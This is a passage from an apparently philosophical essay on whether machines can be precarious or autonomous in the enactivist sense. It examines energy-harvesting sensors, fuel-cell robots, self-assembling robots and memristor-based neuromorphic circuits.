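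Both clocks use a loss to make a measurement. This seems to pose a problem for Di Paolo and Thompson's claim that precariousness is an absence and never a positive property, because a designer can specify how quickly an array loses its magnetic order just as she specifies a resistor's value, and a functional description of the device could include that rate.

They could answer that the device measures a positive state, the remaining charge or magnetic order, and not an absence. The absence is that nothing restores the charge or order during the outage. The clock depends on this absence, since anything that added charge to the capacitor would ruin the measurement, but the absence is not a further component that a designer could add to the circuit.

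This answer preserves the claim but gives less support to their case against functionalism. The rate of decay is all that matters for telling the time, so a functional description can account for at least some kinds of running down. The clocks lack a closed network. The device recharges the timing capacitor or resets the junctions, but the clock's reading does not help keep the device able to do so.

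The clocks also need everything except the timing element to stay much the same. A capacitor clock becomes inaccurate because the capacitor ages, and FLINT's main advantage is that repeated use does not change the rate at which its junctions flip. FLINT's lookup table and measuring circuit also have to last. Di Paolo and Thompson made a similar point about simulated cells, in which the membrane decays according to a fixed rule.

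## Machines that help to secure their own energy

A batteryless sensor does nothing to restore the light that powers it. If a machine searched for energy, its computing would help to power more computing, so the machine might have the loop of dependence that the sensor's processor lacks.

### A computer that finds its own fuel

Villalobos and Dewhurst imagined a machine of this kind to challenge the enactive view that computers cannot be autonomous. Their example is a physical Turing machine, whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols by fixed rules.

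They first illustrate closure with a thermostat. If its temperature sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator does not affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator also warms the air that the sensor measures, so each affects the other. A Turing machine has a similar loop, because what its head writes on the tape affects what it reads later.

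This circle is weaker than the closed network in Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, where each process would stop without another. If the head stopped writing, it could still read the symbols already on the tape, so writing affects reading without enabling it.

Villalobos and Dewhurst therefore need a separate argument that the machine could be precarious. It has four steps:

1. Nothing about a Turing machine dictates how durable it must be. Its builder can make it as robust or as fragile as she likes, provided that it still follows its rules.
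2. An ordinary computer receives energy whether its computations are right or wrong. Engineers design computers this way to suit their users, but computing does not require it.
3. An engineer could therefore design a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and whose computations work out how to find more of it.
4. In that machine, the energy supply would enable the computations and the computations would enable the energy supply, so the two would form a closed loop.

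Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only that this machine would have "at least some degree" of precariousness, "or something close to that". They accept that imagining it does not prove that a computer could be precarious in the full enactive sense. Enactivists connect precariousness with having norms and goals and being a distinct individual, but Villalobos and Dewhurst leave those matters aside.

The step about durability conflates fragility with precariousness. A Turing machine made of ice would be fragile, but it would melt in a warm room whether or not it was computing. Its structure would be precarious only if the machine's own work kept the ice frozen, for example by running a refrigerator. The argument does not need this step, though, because the loop depends on the energy supply, not on fragile parts.

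Whether the loop is precarious under Di Paolo and Thompson's external-support clause depends on the machine's surroundings. Suppose the fuel is sugar solution in scattered puddles. If the machine stops computing, it stops moving and runs out of fuel, even with a puddle a metre away. Nothing outside the loop would restart it, so its computing is precarious. In a full tank of the solution, fuel would keep flowing in whatever the machine computed, so its computing would not be precarious.

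A robot that searches for light is a harder case. If its processor halts in permanent shade, the robot stays there and its capacitor runs down. If the processor halts where sunlight falls every day, the panel eventually recharges the capacitor and the processor restarts, as in a stationary sensor. Sunlight is a convenient energy source partly because it arrives without any action by the robot, but this also makes the robot's own activity less likely to be necessary.

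The imagined machine fails Nave's test, closure of constraints, because its head, tape and motor would survive without fuel and its work renews none of them. Like Nave's digger, it secures its energy without maintaining itself.

### Software that manages a small supply

The fuel-seeking Turing machine is imaginary, but many real devices run software that adjusts their work to the energy available. Sliper and colleagues call this approach energy-driven computing. Designers of battery-powered devices usually fix what the device must do and then minimise the energy it uses. In energy-driven computing, designers start with the energy the surroundings are likely to supply and try to make the device do as much as possible with it.

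Software can keep an outdoor solar device from using more energy than it harvests each day by waking it less often or running its processor more slowly, but the amount harvested depends mostly on the weather and the panel.

Hardware can also match the amount of stored energy to the task. Capybara, a system from 2018, has several banks of capacitors and connects more or fewer of them as needed, so that a large task does not run out of energy halfway through. With its 100-microfarad capacitor, the illustrative device described earlier charges in 2.88 seconds and has 0.288 millijoules to use. If it could connect ten times the capacitance, it would have 2.88 millijoules, perhaps enough for a radio message, but charging would take 28.8 seconds at the same incoming power. It could use the small bank to react quickly and the large one to send messages.

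Capybara and the checkpointing systems are designed to treat power failures as normal. *Managing Task Execution for Unknown Workloads in Batteryless IoT* tests software designed to keep a device from ever shutting down. The simulated device has a solar panel of about 6 by 4 centimetres, a temperature sensor and a long-range radio. Every 30 seconds it wakes, measures the temperature, the capacitor's voltage and the incoming current, and then either sends a message or goes back to sleep. It shuts down if the voltage falls below 1.8 volts and restarts at 2.3 volts. The sunlight data came from a year of measurements in Hveragerði, Iceland, with 45 days set aside for the final tests.

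The software has to choose without an estimate of how much energy the next message will take. Based on the study's radio settings, a short message over a good connection takes about 3 millijoules to send, while a long one over a poor connection takes about 3.5 joules. With the smallest capacitor, skipping one of the messages that use the most energy saves enough for roughly a day and a half of sleep.

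The researchers compared several ways of deciding:

- A fixed threshold allows a message only when the capacitor is above a set voltage.
- AsTAR, an older method, tries to keep the capacitor near a target voltage by changing the number of messages per day.
- Approximated prediction uses the voltage drop during an earlier message to estimate the effect of the next one, and sends only if the device should stay safely above 1.8 volts.
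- A small neural network, trained by trial and error in the simulation, receives penalties for power failures and rewards for successful messages.

With capacitors of about 1 to 1.5 farads or larger, approximated prediction sent more than 1,000 messages a day, nearly as many as a hypothetical scheduler with perfect knowledge of whether the next message would cause a power failure. Sending so often also caused more power failures than the cautious methods did. Two methods eliminated power failures at most capacitor sizes but sent fewer messages: the 3.45-volt threshold and a version of the neural network trained with rewards that favoured staying on.

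AsTAR sent the fewest messages but spread them most evenly. With capacitors above 2.5 farads, it was the only method that kept sending through the night, and it cut the longest daily gap between messages from about eight hours to about one. Above 5.5 farads, simple thresholds worked well enough that the researchers saw little reason to use anything more complex. They have not yet tested the methods on physical devices.

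### Whether the software is adaptive

Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005 because self-production alone did not seem to explain how an organism's situation could be better or worse while it was still alive. An adaptive system near the limits of what it can survive responds differently depending on whether its condition is moving towards a limit or away from it, and acts to reverse any movement towards a limit.

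AsTAR does something very similar. When the voltage is below the target range, it compares the latest reading with the previous one. If the voltage is rising, it adds one message to the daily total, and if it is falling, it halves the total. It therefore responds to a trend and tends to reverse a decline. The fixed threshold of 3.45 volts responds only to the current level, so it is not adaptive in this sense, however well it prevents power failures.

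AsTAR still lacks the kind of limit Di Paolo had in mind. The device switches off at 1.8 volts with its hardware intact, whereas an organism that crosses its limit dies. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. He explains it partly by the system's ability to track its own physical states and compare them with encoded optimal ones. AsTAR tracks a voltage and compares it with an encoded target, but the device does not maintain itself, and a designer chose the target to keep the messages coming.

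### Whether saving energy closes the loop

A researcher can test whether the capacitor's charge depends on the scheduling software by stopping the software in one of two ways. If she replaces it with a program that sends a message at every opportunity, the capacitor soon runs down, and the software seems to have been keeping the device going. If she halts the processor altogether, as in the earlier test, the capacitor stays at least as full as any scheduler could have kept it. The software protects the capacitor only from the device's own activity, so saving energy does not close the loop.

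Organisms save energy too, and a hibernating bear survives the winter partly by using less. But the bear gathered its reserves by eating, and it cannot stop using energy entirely because its body needs constant upkeep, whereas the sensor can stop all activity without harm.

A device can sometimes increase the energy it takes in. A solar panel delivers the most power at a particular voltage, which changes with the light, and many harvesting circuits continually adjust to stay near it. Sliper and colleagues describe a sensor, Permamote, with such a circuit. Like the self-powered converter, this circuit can help maintain its own supply, though the program that takes the measurements need not be involved. Software can also make room for more energy by using some to send a message before the capacitor is full.

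These gains are small compared with the differences between places. Sliper and colleagues list a power density of about 100 milliwatts per square centimetre for outdoor light and 100 microwatts for diffuse office light, a thousandfold difference. Adjusting a sensor on a desk could not make up that difference, but a machine that could move might find a better spot.

### Robots that run on flies

In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) wanted to build robots that run on raw food. They define an autonomous robot as one that takes energy from its environment and does tasks needing more energy in total than it had at the start. By this definition, NASA's solar-powered Mars rover Spirit was already autonomous. So is any batteryless sensor that works for long enough, because the definition does not require the robot's behaviour to help it get energy.

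The robot EcoBot-II ran on eight microbial fuel cells. In each cell, bacteria break down food in a chamber without oxygen, and some of the electrons they release pass to an electrode. The electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with hydrogen ions and oxygen from the air to form water. This current can power a device.

The fuel cells contained bacteria from sewage sludge, which fed on dead flies, one per cell. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe first running the cells down to a baseline of 35 microamps each, so that the robot's energy would come from the flies. With the 2.7-kilohm resistor used to discharge them, this current corresponds to about 3 microwatts per cell, or 26 microwatts for all eight. The output rose after feeding, but the robot still could not drive its motors continuously.

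The robot stored charge in a bank of capacitors and worked in bursts, much like a batteryless sensor. About every 14 minutes, it moved for two or three seconds, covering two or three centimetres, and sent a temperature reading by radio. It took six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In longer trials with one fly per cell, it ran for 11 days on average and covered about two metres.

EcoBot-II did not have the loop that Villalobos and Dewhurst imagined. People put the flies in and moistened the electrodes by hand, and the robot could not catch food or remove its waste. It steered towards a halogen lamp, which supplied none of its energy. Moving used energy from the flies without bringing in any more, so in this respect the robot resembled a sensor sending messages.

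EcoBot-III came closer to securing its own energy. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* mentions a feeding strategy that used pheromones and ultraviolet light to attract flies. The review *Microbial fuel cells* calls EcoBot-III the first self-sustaining robot with its own circulatory system, and notes that its predecessors still depended on people to feed them or replace their chemicals.

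If EcoBot-III has to fetch what its bacteria consume, its processes form a loop in which the bacteria power the machinery and the machinery brings them food and water. Each would stop without the other, unless someone else fed the bacteria. But the robot ran on sludge for only seven days before a mechanical failure, which it could not repair itself, required human intervention.

The metabolism in these robots belongs to the bacteria, which use the food to maintain themselves while the electrode draws off a small part of the energy. Each living bacterium has closure of constraints with or without the robot, but the robot's wheels and circuits do not gain closure by depending on the bacteria. *Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications* describes a long-term plan for a "living" robot, between a mouse and a rat in size, whose biological component would also supply the energy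 for self-maintenance. Whether that robot counted as living would depend on whether it used the energy to renew its artificial parts.

The EcoBot team hoped for a symbiosis in which the bacteria also benefited. The fuel cells offer some support for this, because some of the bacteria pass electrons directly to the electrode, as our own cells pass electrons to oxygen. Current flowing through the robot's circuit therefore helps these bacteria release energy from their food. But a resistor can help them in the same way, and the bacteria typically spent a day connected to one before they powered the robot.

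### Behaviour evolved under an artificial metabolism

A robot's energy supply might also shape its behaviour. Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues investigated this in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (2010), using a simulated robot powered by simulated microbial fuel cells. The robot had a camera and faced a standard two-resource problem. The researchers evolved its controller by testing many versions, keeping the most successful and varying them over successive generations.

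The evolved robots settled into regular cycles of behaviour that Lowe and colleagues call "motivation-like" states. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, a review of related work, reports that the robots also came to anticipate what they would sense, which they did by turning and tilting the camera.

Lowe and colleagues then changed the limits that the artificial metabolism placed on the robot. The robot became worse at anticipating, even when they made the limits much looser. They took this as support for the idea that robots need motivation grounded in their own energy needs to be adaptive.

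A simpler explanation is that evolution fits a controller to the conditions it meets, so a robot evolved on a slippery floor might also do worse on carpet, even though carpet is easier to walk on. To show that metabolism matters in some special way, one would have to compare the effect of changing it with the effect of an equally large change unrelated to the robot's energy. Even if metabolism turns out to be special, the simulated robot is no more precarious than the simulated bacteria described earlier.

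### Robots that replace their own parts

After the mechanical failure of EcoBot-III, an obvious next step is a robot that can repair itself. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. The robot must grow on its own or with physical help only from robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material from outside, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

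The robots consist of bars called Truss Links, which are 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43 centimetres and have magnetic connectors at both ends. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined, crawled off a ledge and folded up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

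The robot could also replace a "dead" bar. When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts, pulls in its magnets and lets go, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death. In the demonstration, the robot attached itself to a spare bar and dropped its old walking stick, which rolled down the slope. It then toppled twice to get into position and picked up the spare.

No batteryless sensor does anything like this. The tetrahedron's shape turns the stretching of its bars into walking, so the shape is a constraint in Nave's sense, and the robot's own movements produced it. But the bars are also constraints, and the robot cannot make them. Each bar contains more than $200 of materials and arrives with motors, electronics and a charged battery. The connectors are purely magnetic, so a new bar's battery cannot recharge the others.

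The robot also depended on a human operator, who steered it from a keyboard, partly by starting prepared movements. The team spent 37 attempts adjusting the course while the operator learned to control the robot. After the last adjustment, folding a tetrahedron took six more attempts. The flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron formed in 44.3% of 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues' conditions exclude physical help but allow remote control, so a robot can meet them while a person makes all its decisions.

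Ready-made parts count against the robot even though animals need ready-made ingredients too, because a bar with its own motors and battery is more like a transplanted organ than a meal. Humans cannot make nine of the amino acids in their proteins and have to eat them, but an amino acid is only a building material. The body must still join hundreds of them in the right order to make a typical enzyme. *Self-Concern Across Scales* draws a similar distinction between machines that copy themselves from supplied materials and systems that continuously synthesise their own parts.

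*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes an unfinished attempt to design a machine that would extract materials from the Moon and copy itself, mainly by 3D printing. If the machine worked, it would come much closer to closure of constraints than the Truss Links do, because it would make its own working parts.

A smaller step might be possible for a sensor. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* predicts that future robots will have energy harvesters and energy stores that heal themselves. A harvesting device that used some of its own energy for repairs would have a part that both supported the device's work and depended on it. Some self-healing materials would not qualify because they heal without energy from the device, sometimes in response to water or sunlight, and would continue to heal even if the rest of the device had stopped.

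### What each machine adds to a batteryless sensor

| Machine | What it adds | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Dewhurst's imagined Turing machine | Computing that finds the energy it runs on | The fuel and all the machine's parts |
| Device running AsTAR | A response to whether stored energy is rising or falling | The light, the target voltage and all the parts |
| EcoBot-II | Energy from raw food, by way of living bacteria | Feeding, the first moistening of the electrodes, and all the artificial parts |
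| EcoBot-III | Collection of food and water, and removal of waste | Repairs and all the artificial parts |
| Lowe and colleagues' simulated robot | Behaviour fitted to a particular metabolism | The rules of the simulation and the computer's electricity |
| Truss Link robot | Assembly of its own structure and replacement of dead parts | Finished bars, charged batteries and an operator |

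## Neuromorphic sensors that run on harvested energy

Most of the devices described so far keep their energy supply separate from their computing. A panel or a fuel cell fills a capacitor, and a processor later drains it. In some neuromorphic devices, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, a breath, a touch or a flash of light produces a pulse of current that serves as both power and signal. Unlike flash memory, these devices store information in components whose physical structure changes as current passes. In some of them, that structure breaks down again when the voltage is removed. These devices seem closer to a living body than an ordinary sensor does, and one of the teams has made the comparison itself.

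### Memristors

A memristor is a two-terminal component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, unlike that of an ordinary resistor. For example, a memristor may start with a very high resistance and drop to a low one after a voltage pulse, so its resistance records that the pulse occurred.

One common type of memristor has a thin insulating layer between two metal electrodes, one of them silver. A voltage across the layer draws silver ions out of the electrode. The ions turn back into metal inside the insulator and form a filament. When the filament bridges the gap between the electrodes, the resistance falls sharply.

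When the voltage ends, a thick filament can persist for a long time, but a thin one breaks up by itself, according to *Synapse-Mimetic Hardware-Implemented Resistive Random-Access Memory for Artificial Neural Network*. A thin thread of silver has more surface, and so more surface energy, than the same silver gathered into balls. *Spontaneous Threshold Lowering Neuron using Second‐Order Diffusive Memristor* describes, from electron-microscope images, how the atoms therefore move along the thread until it separates into particles with tiny gaps between them.

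A diffusive memristor's state fades, while a drift memristor's state lasts. According to *A Multilayer Neural Network Merging Image Preprocessing and Pattern Recognition* (2019), HP Labs made the first drift memristor in 2008 and a University of Massachusetts group presented the first diffusive one in 2016. Many drift memristors use no silver and conduct through chains of missing oxygen atoms in an oxide.

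In *Surface diffusion-limited lifetime of silver and copper nanofilaments in resistive switching devices*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that silver and copper filaments last from a few microseconds to several months or even years, and they explain the whole range by the movement of atoms over the filament's surface. Short-lived and long-lived filaments therefore differ in degree, and a designer can choose roughly how long a memory lasts.

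A drift memristor can act as a synapse, because the strength of a synapse should stay the same between changes. A diffusive memristor can act as a neuron when connected in parallel with a capacitor. Incoming pulses charge the capacitor, which leaks a little between them. If the pulses come fast enough, the voltage reaches the memristor's threshold, a filament forms, and the capacitor discharges through it in a burst of current like a nerve impulse. The filament then breaks up, and the capacitor can charge again.

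### Matching the harvester to the circuit

A memristor generates no power, so something has to drive it. Connecting a harvester directly would make the converter and the processor unnecessary, but the harvester's voltage has to be high enough, and much of it may never reach the memristor. The harvester has a resistance of its own, and the two resistances share the voltage:

V_memristor = V_harvester × R_memristor / (R_memristor + R_harvester)

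If the two resistances are equal, the memristor receives half the voltage. A harvester that produces 0.6 volts would then supply it with 0.3 volts, which is too little to switch a memristor that needs 0.5 volts but easily enough for one that needs 0.07.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces*, lowered the switching voltage of silver memristors by coating them with protein nanowires, conducting threads about three nanometres wide harvested from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*. The coating probably makes it easier for silver ions to turn into metal. Across 117 devices the average switching voltage was 65 millivolts, about a tenth of what similar memristors need and within the range of nerve impulses. Switching took less than a billionth of a watt.

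### A sensor powered by moisture

A thicker film of the same nanowires supplied the power. Fu and colleagues placed it between gold electrodes and left an opening at the top, so that the upper part took up more moisture from the air than the lower. This difference produces a steady voltage. *Bio-hydrovoltaic technology* attributes moisture electricity in general to water molecules attaching to and leaving a surface, which upsets the balance of charge there.

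The film produced about 40 nanowatts per square centimetre. The Washington sensor would need about 70 square centimetres of it to run in its lowest-power mode, but the memristor circuit needs only a small patch. The review *Harnessing the Power from Ambient Moisture with Hygroscopic Materials* cites one such film that produced electricity for more than 1,500 hours, or about two months.

Researchers disagree about which of the bacterium's threads produce the power, though the dispute does not affect the measured voltage. Earlier researchers credited the hair-like pili. Dahl, Neu and colleagues (2024), in *Ultrahigh-mobility microbial cytochrome nanowires generate power from humidity*, attribute the power to threads of a different protein, which conduct electrons 20,000 times better than the pili.

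Fu and colleagues first built a sweat detector. As the humidity rose from 50 to 60%, the voltage the film delivered to the circuit rose from under 30 millivolts to over 100. The film's own voltage hardly changed, but its internal resistance fell, so more of the voltage reached the circuit. On dry skin, the voltage on the artificial neuron's capacitor stayed below 10 millivolts. After exercise, it climbed to about 40. Because it had built up slowly, this was enough to switch the memristor, and the neuron fired.

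Other versions respond to touch or light. The film provides a steady voltage, and a pressure sensor or light sensor controls how much of it reaches the neuron. These versions therefore get their energy from moisture and their signal from touch or light, rather than both from one event.

The breathing sensor uses a flat film with its electrodes side by side, which gives no voltage in still air but produces a pulse when a breath dampens it unevenly. A patch of 0.3 square centimetres charged a 10-microfarad capacitor. At a normal rate of 18 breaths a minute, the capacitor lost enough charge between breaths to stay below 30 millivolts, and the sensor's artificial neuron did not fire. At 60 breaths a minute, the voltage reached about 40 millivolts, and the neuron fired and triggered a warning light.

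At 40 millivolts, that capacitor holds 8 billionths of a joule. The illustrative device with a processor uses 36,000 times as much in one burst. But the claim of self-sufficiency covers only the sensing and the decision. The warning light is in a separate circuit with a conventional amplifier. Given its size, the breath sensor produces at most about 3 nanowatts, far too little to run the light or the amplifier.

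### A circuit that stores what it learns

The breathing sensor keeps no lasting record of what it senses. Seung Ju Kim, J. Joshua Yang and colleagues at the University of Southern California included one in a system they published in *Nature Sensors* in 2026. Gruet's article for the university, *USC Scientists Built a Tiny System That Thinks Like a Brain* (2026), describes the system as fully analogue and the size of a coin, with no battery or processor. Yang calls the incoming signal "the source of energy to power the system".

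*Sensing, Encoding, and Memory in a Self-Powered Analog Neuromorphic System*, a summary of the paper, describes a design in which a light cell and a plastic film that produces a voltage under pressure each drive a diffusive memristor. A stronger light or a harder press gives a higher voltage, so the filament bridges the gap sooner and the memristor fires earlier. This encodes both brightness and pressure as firing times, which the circuit can compare.

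A drift memristor stores the comparison as a change in conductance that remains after the light and pressure have gone. The change is large when light and pressure are similar in strength, because the two spikes overlap, and it shrinks as the inputs differ more and the spikes move further apart. In a test that held the light constant and varied the pressure, plotting the change against the difference between the inputs gave a bell-shaped curve.

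Neither account gives the circuit's power consumption, and both of the larger applications were simulations. One placed many such units across a landscape to locate lightning. Each unit would store the delay between flash and thunder, which is about three seconds for every kilometre to the strike. The other combined muscle signals with pressure readings from insoles to recognise what a person was doing, and raised accuracy from 58% to 79%. Gruet's suggestion that such devices could work outdoors for years without maintenance is a prediction.

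### Electricity from touch

Triboelectric generators work on the same principle as a balloon rubbed on hair. Two materials exchange charge when they touch, and pulling them apart creates a voltage that can drive a current. The review *Triboelectric-memristive coupling for self-powered neuromorphic computing* (2026) gives typical outputs of 100 to 1,000 volts but only microamps per square centimetre. The moisture film produced too little voltage, but triboelectric generators produce far more than the one to three volts that most memristors need, and they deliver it in irregular pulses.

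The review describes what the pulses do with a general equation:

dx/dt = f(x, v(t), T, H)

Here x is the internal state of the memory device, such as the length of a filament or the amount of trapped charge, v(t) is the generator's voltage over time, T is the temperature and H is the humidity. The device's conductance depends on x. A single weak pulse changes x only briefly, but if pulses arrive faster than x relaxes, the changes add up and can become lasting. How quickly x relaxes depends on the design.

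| Device driven by triboelectric pulses | What the pulses change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor with an ion gel | Ions gather beside the conducting channel | About 10 to 100 milliseconds, or longer after repeated pulses |
| Floating-gate transistor | Charge collects on an insulated layer | Seconds to minutes |
| Perovskite memristor | Ions move through a soft crystal | Briefly after a few pulses, longer after many |

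Updating a single device takes femtojoules to picojoules, at least a thousand times less energy than one firing of the breathing sensor's neuron. Researchers have also connected such devices in arrays. One recognised handwritten digits traced by touch, and another, of 28 by 28 perovskite memristors, recalled greyscale images.

Most of this work remains in the laboratory. Humidity drains the charge that the generators depend on, and uneven pulses make stored values drift at random. Engineers can smooth the supply with rectifiers and small capacitors, but the timing of the pulses also carries the sensor's information, so too much smoothing erases it. Designers of conventional sensors can filter the supply as heavily as they like, because the readings travel to the processor separately.

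### Spending less when energy is short

A spiking chip can also adjust its own energy use. Its neurons use energy mainly when they fire, and raising their firing threshold makes them fire less. *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems* (Calle-Ortiz, Guan and colleagues, 2025) applies this in ASPEN, a method proposed for wearables and batteryless devices.

Raising the threshold of an ordinary trained network sharply reduces its accuracy, which fell from 84.7% to 20.2% on one set of movement recordings when the threshold rose from 1.0 to 1.4. Calle-Ortiz and colleagues therefore varied the threshold at random during training. At 1.4, the best resulting network was within about 2% of the original accuracy and produced 62.5% fewer spikes.

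They trained and tested the networks in software, then ran them on a neuromorphic chip, the SynSense Xylo, on a development board. The chip's power fell from about 250 microwatts to 120 at the same accuracy as the ordinary network. But they fed it recorded data already converted into spikes, and they report no run on harvested power. The battery lives they give, such as 128 days from a small wristband battery, are calculations. They also set thresholds by hand at fixed levels, so the evaluation did not show a chip responding to a supply that rose and fell.

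Harvested energy might be enough to run the chip. The seven-square-centimetre panel assumed for the illustrative device supplies about 100 microwatts under indoor lights, a little less than the chip needs. The nanowire film would have to cover 3,000 square centimetres, roughly five sheets of office paper. Even on harvested power, ASPEN would only reduce the chip's own energy use, like the message schedulers described earlier.

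### The comparison with a living organism

In *Self-sustaining, Green Neuromorphic Interfaces*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the 2021 work, the team wrote that the system achieves full energy self-sustainability, "much like the self-autonomy in a living organism". They made the comparison because the system takes its energy from its surroundings without a battery and its neurons work at the same low voltages as living ones.

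Organisms also live on outside energy, and the match in voltage is a considerable technical achievement because it lets a weak natural source drive the circuit unaided. But the energy still comes from the air, and "self-sustaining" here means only that nobody has to supply a battery or a cable. The system meets Boden's weakest sense of metabolism, the need for energy to keep working.

Fu and colleagues found that the film's voltage held steady with nothing connected to it, so the memristor, the capacitor and the neuron's firing contribute nothing to the supply. If someone cut the film's wires, the neuron would stop but the film would go on producing a voltage, as an ordinary sensor's panel does when the processor halts.

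A living neuron also works at tens of millivolts, but it maintains that voltage itself. Protein pumps in its membrane move ions against their natural flow. The cell uses ATP to run these pumps and to replace them as they wear out, and when the ATP runs out, the voltage decays. The artificial neuron's capacitor receives its charge from the film and does nothing to obtain more.

A living *Geobacter* uses its nanowires to pass on electrons left over from its metabolism. This lets the metabolism continue and supply the energy to build more nanowires, so in the bacterium they belong to a closed network. The device uses nanowires that someone has removed from that network, purified and dried on a surface. Fu and colleagues also showed that a memristor lost its low-voltage switching when they washed the film off and regained it when they deposited a fresh layer. They presented this as a way to reconfigure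 the device, and it is a useful one, but it relies on the experimenters to renew the material, whereas the bacterium builds its own nanowires.

### What changes in the verdict

An ordinary solar sensor failed the test for a closed network because, apart from a small loop in the converter, its computing did nothing to maintain its energy supply or its parts. Brain-like circuits differ in three ways that could matter for this test.

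The most promising difference is that state fades without activity. A filament in a diffusive memristor is a physical structure that channels current, so it counts as a constraint in Nave's sense. Like the iron threads in the acid bath, it also needs something to maintain it. If conduction helped to preserve the filament, the filament and the conduction would form a small loop like the converter's.

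Fu and colleagues' memristor switches on at about 70 millivolts and off only near zero. At 15 millivolts, a level at which the simulated neuron stayed silent, an existing filament would probably survive but a broken one would not re-form. The converter also had a range in which it could continue but not restart, but its control circuit's work raised the voltage it ran on. A filament can only reduce the voltage that holds it together, because it lowers the memristor's resistance and therefore its share of the voltage. In the artificial neuron, the filament reduces this voltage drastically by emptying the capacitor. Each firing therefore destroys the filament that made it possible, which lets the neuron fire again but is the reverse of self-maintenance.

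The Southern California circuit also differs in that it learns in the material. It stores what it has learned as the conductance of one component, with no file that an engineer could reload elsewhere. This makes it a candidate for mortal computation, though a single conductance would be easy to measure and reproduce. But Gruet reports that the memory lasts indefinitely once the signals stop, so it needs no upkeep. Kim also says that unrelated signals fade while repeated ones grow stronger. Since the drift memristor keeps its setting, the fading presumably happens in the diffusive memristors, before a signal leaves a lasting mark. The memory is therefore the least precarious part of the circuit, and erasing it would not reduce the energy supplied by the light cell or by pressing on the film.

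Finally, the harvested energy in these circuits may also be the signal. As with the bicycle counter described earlier, this shortens the map of processes without closing it into a loop, because the neuron does not affect the harvesting. The review's equation for triboelectric devices is also one-way, since the generator's voltage changes the memory but the memory does not affect how the voltage is produced, beyond its small effect as an electrical load.

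Powering a circuit directly from its signal removes the converter, the only part of the ordinary sensor that arguably had closure. The circuit also has little or no stored energy to manage, so it is close to the simplest organism Boden imagined, which is helpless whenever the environment supplies no energy.

The review sets out the aim of building circuits whose learned state would regulate how they capture energy. The energy supply would then depend in turn on the learned state, but only if harvesting stopped without it. If the learned state only improved the harvest, its effect would be contextual.

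### A fading memory that earns its keep

The strongest candidate, then, would combine a memory that lasts only while the device uses it with an energy supply that depends on that memory. Nobody seems to have built such a device, but the existing parts suggest how it might work.

A hypothetical sensor has a solar panel on a small motor and stands in a courtyard where the sun reaches it from only one direction. Each position of the panel has its own diffusive memristor, whose filament lasts about two days. When the panel faces the sun, its current passes through that position's memristor and thickens the filament. At night a spring turns the panel to face a wall. At dawn the motor, using charge left in a capacitor, turns it to whichever position has a filament that still conducts.

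In sunny weather, the filament brings the panel to the light, which renews the filament. After a week of cloud the filament is gone, and the panel keeps facing the wall even if the sun returns. Sunlight is necessary for the loop but not sufficient, so by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, the harvesting and the memory form a closed network of precarious processes. This is a better case than the converter because the fading structure holds something the device acquired through its own past activity, and because the device loses its whole energy supply when the loop fails.

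The result depends on details, as it did with the converter. If the wall reflected enough light to run the motor, the sensor could search for the sun again and the loop would no longer be precarious. The spring is also suspect, since its only purpose is to make forgetting harmful. An engineer would get a better device by leaving the panel in place or storing its best position in a drift memristor. Motors also need far more power than the nanowatts on which these memristors run, so the design would need a larger panel and would have to move in bursts, as EcoBot-II did.

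Closure of constraints requires more. The filament would resemble the channel that Nave's digger maintains, because the panel, motor and electrodes would all outlast it. When a filament breaks up, even its silver remains in the insulator and the electrode, where it can form another filament.

To close that gap, the device would have to use the energy it harvests to renew the parts that do the harvesting and switching, and those parts would have to need renewing. The nanowire film comes nearest, since a fresh layer restores a memristor that has lost its film. The device would have to make the protein and lay it down where it was needed. *Geobacter* already makes the protein, but if the device kept living bacteria to do this, the closed network would be inside the bacteria, as it is in the EcoBots.

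## What precariousness would show about minds

A device could pass every test described so far without anyone knowing whether it had a mind. The tests concern how a system's processes and parts depend on one another, and only a further argument connects this with experience. Pieced together from several writers, it runs:

1. A system has experiences only if some things matter to it.
2. Things matter to a system only if its own continuation is at stake.
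3. Its own continuation is at stake only if it is precarious.
4. Therefore, a system that is not precarious has no experiences.

The three premises imply that systems that are not precarious have no experience, but they leave open whether precarious systems do. They would rule out experience in the solar sensor's processor, which runs only on harvested power, but not in the converter in dim light.

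### Where the premises come from

The link between continuation and precariousness goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, author of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness* (Meincke, 2023) sets out Jonas's reasoning. Unlike a stone, which stays the same stone by keeping its material, an organism stays the same organism only by constantly replacing its material. Jonas calls this "needful freedom" because the organism does not depend on any particular atoms but must keep finding new ones. If the exchange stops, the organism ceases to exist and only its matter is left. This last claim is too strong as it stands, since a dried tardigrade can suspend the exchange and survive.

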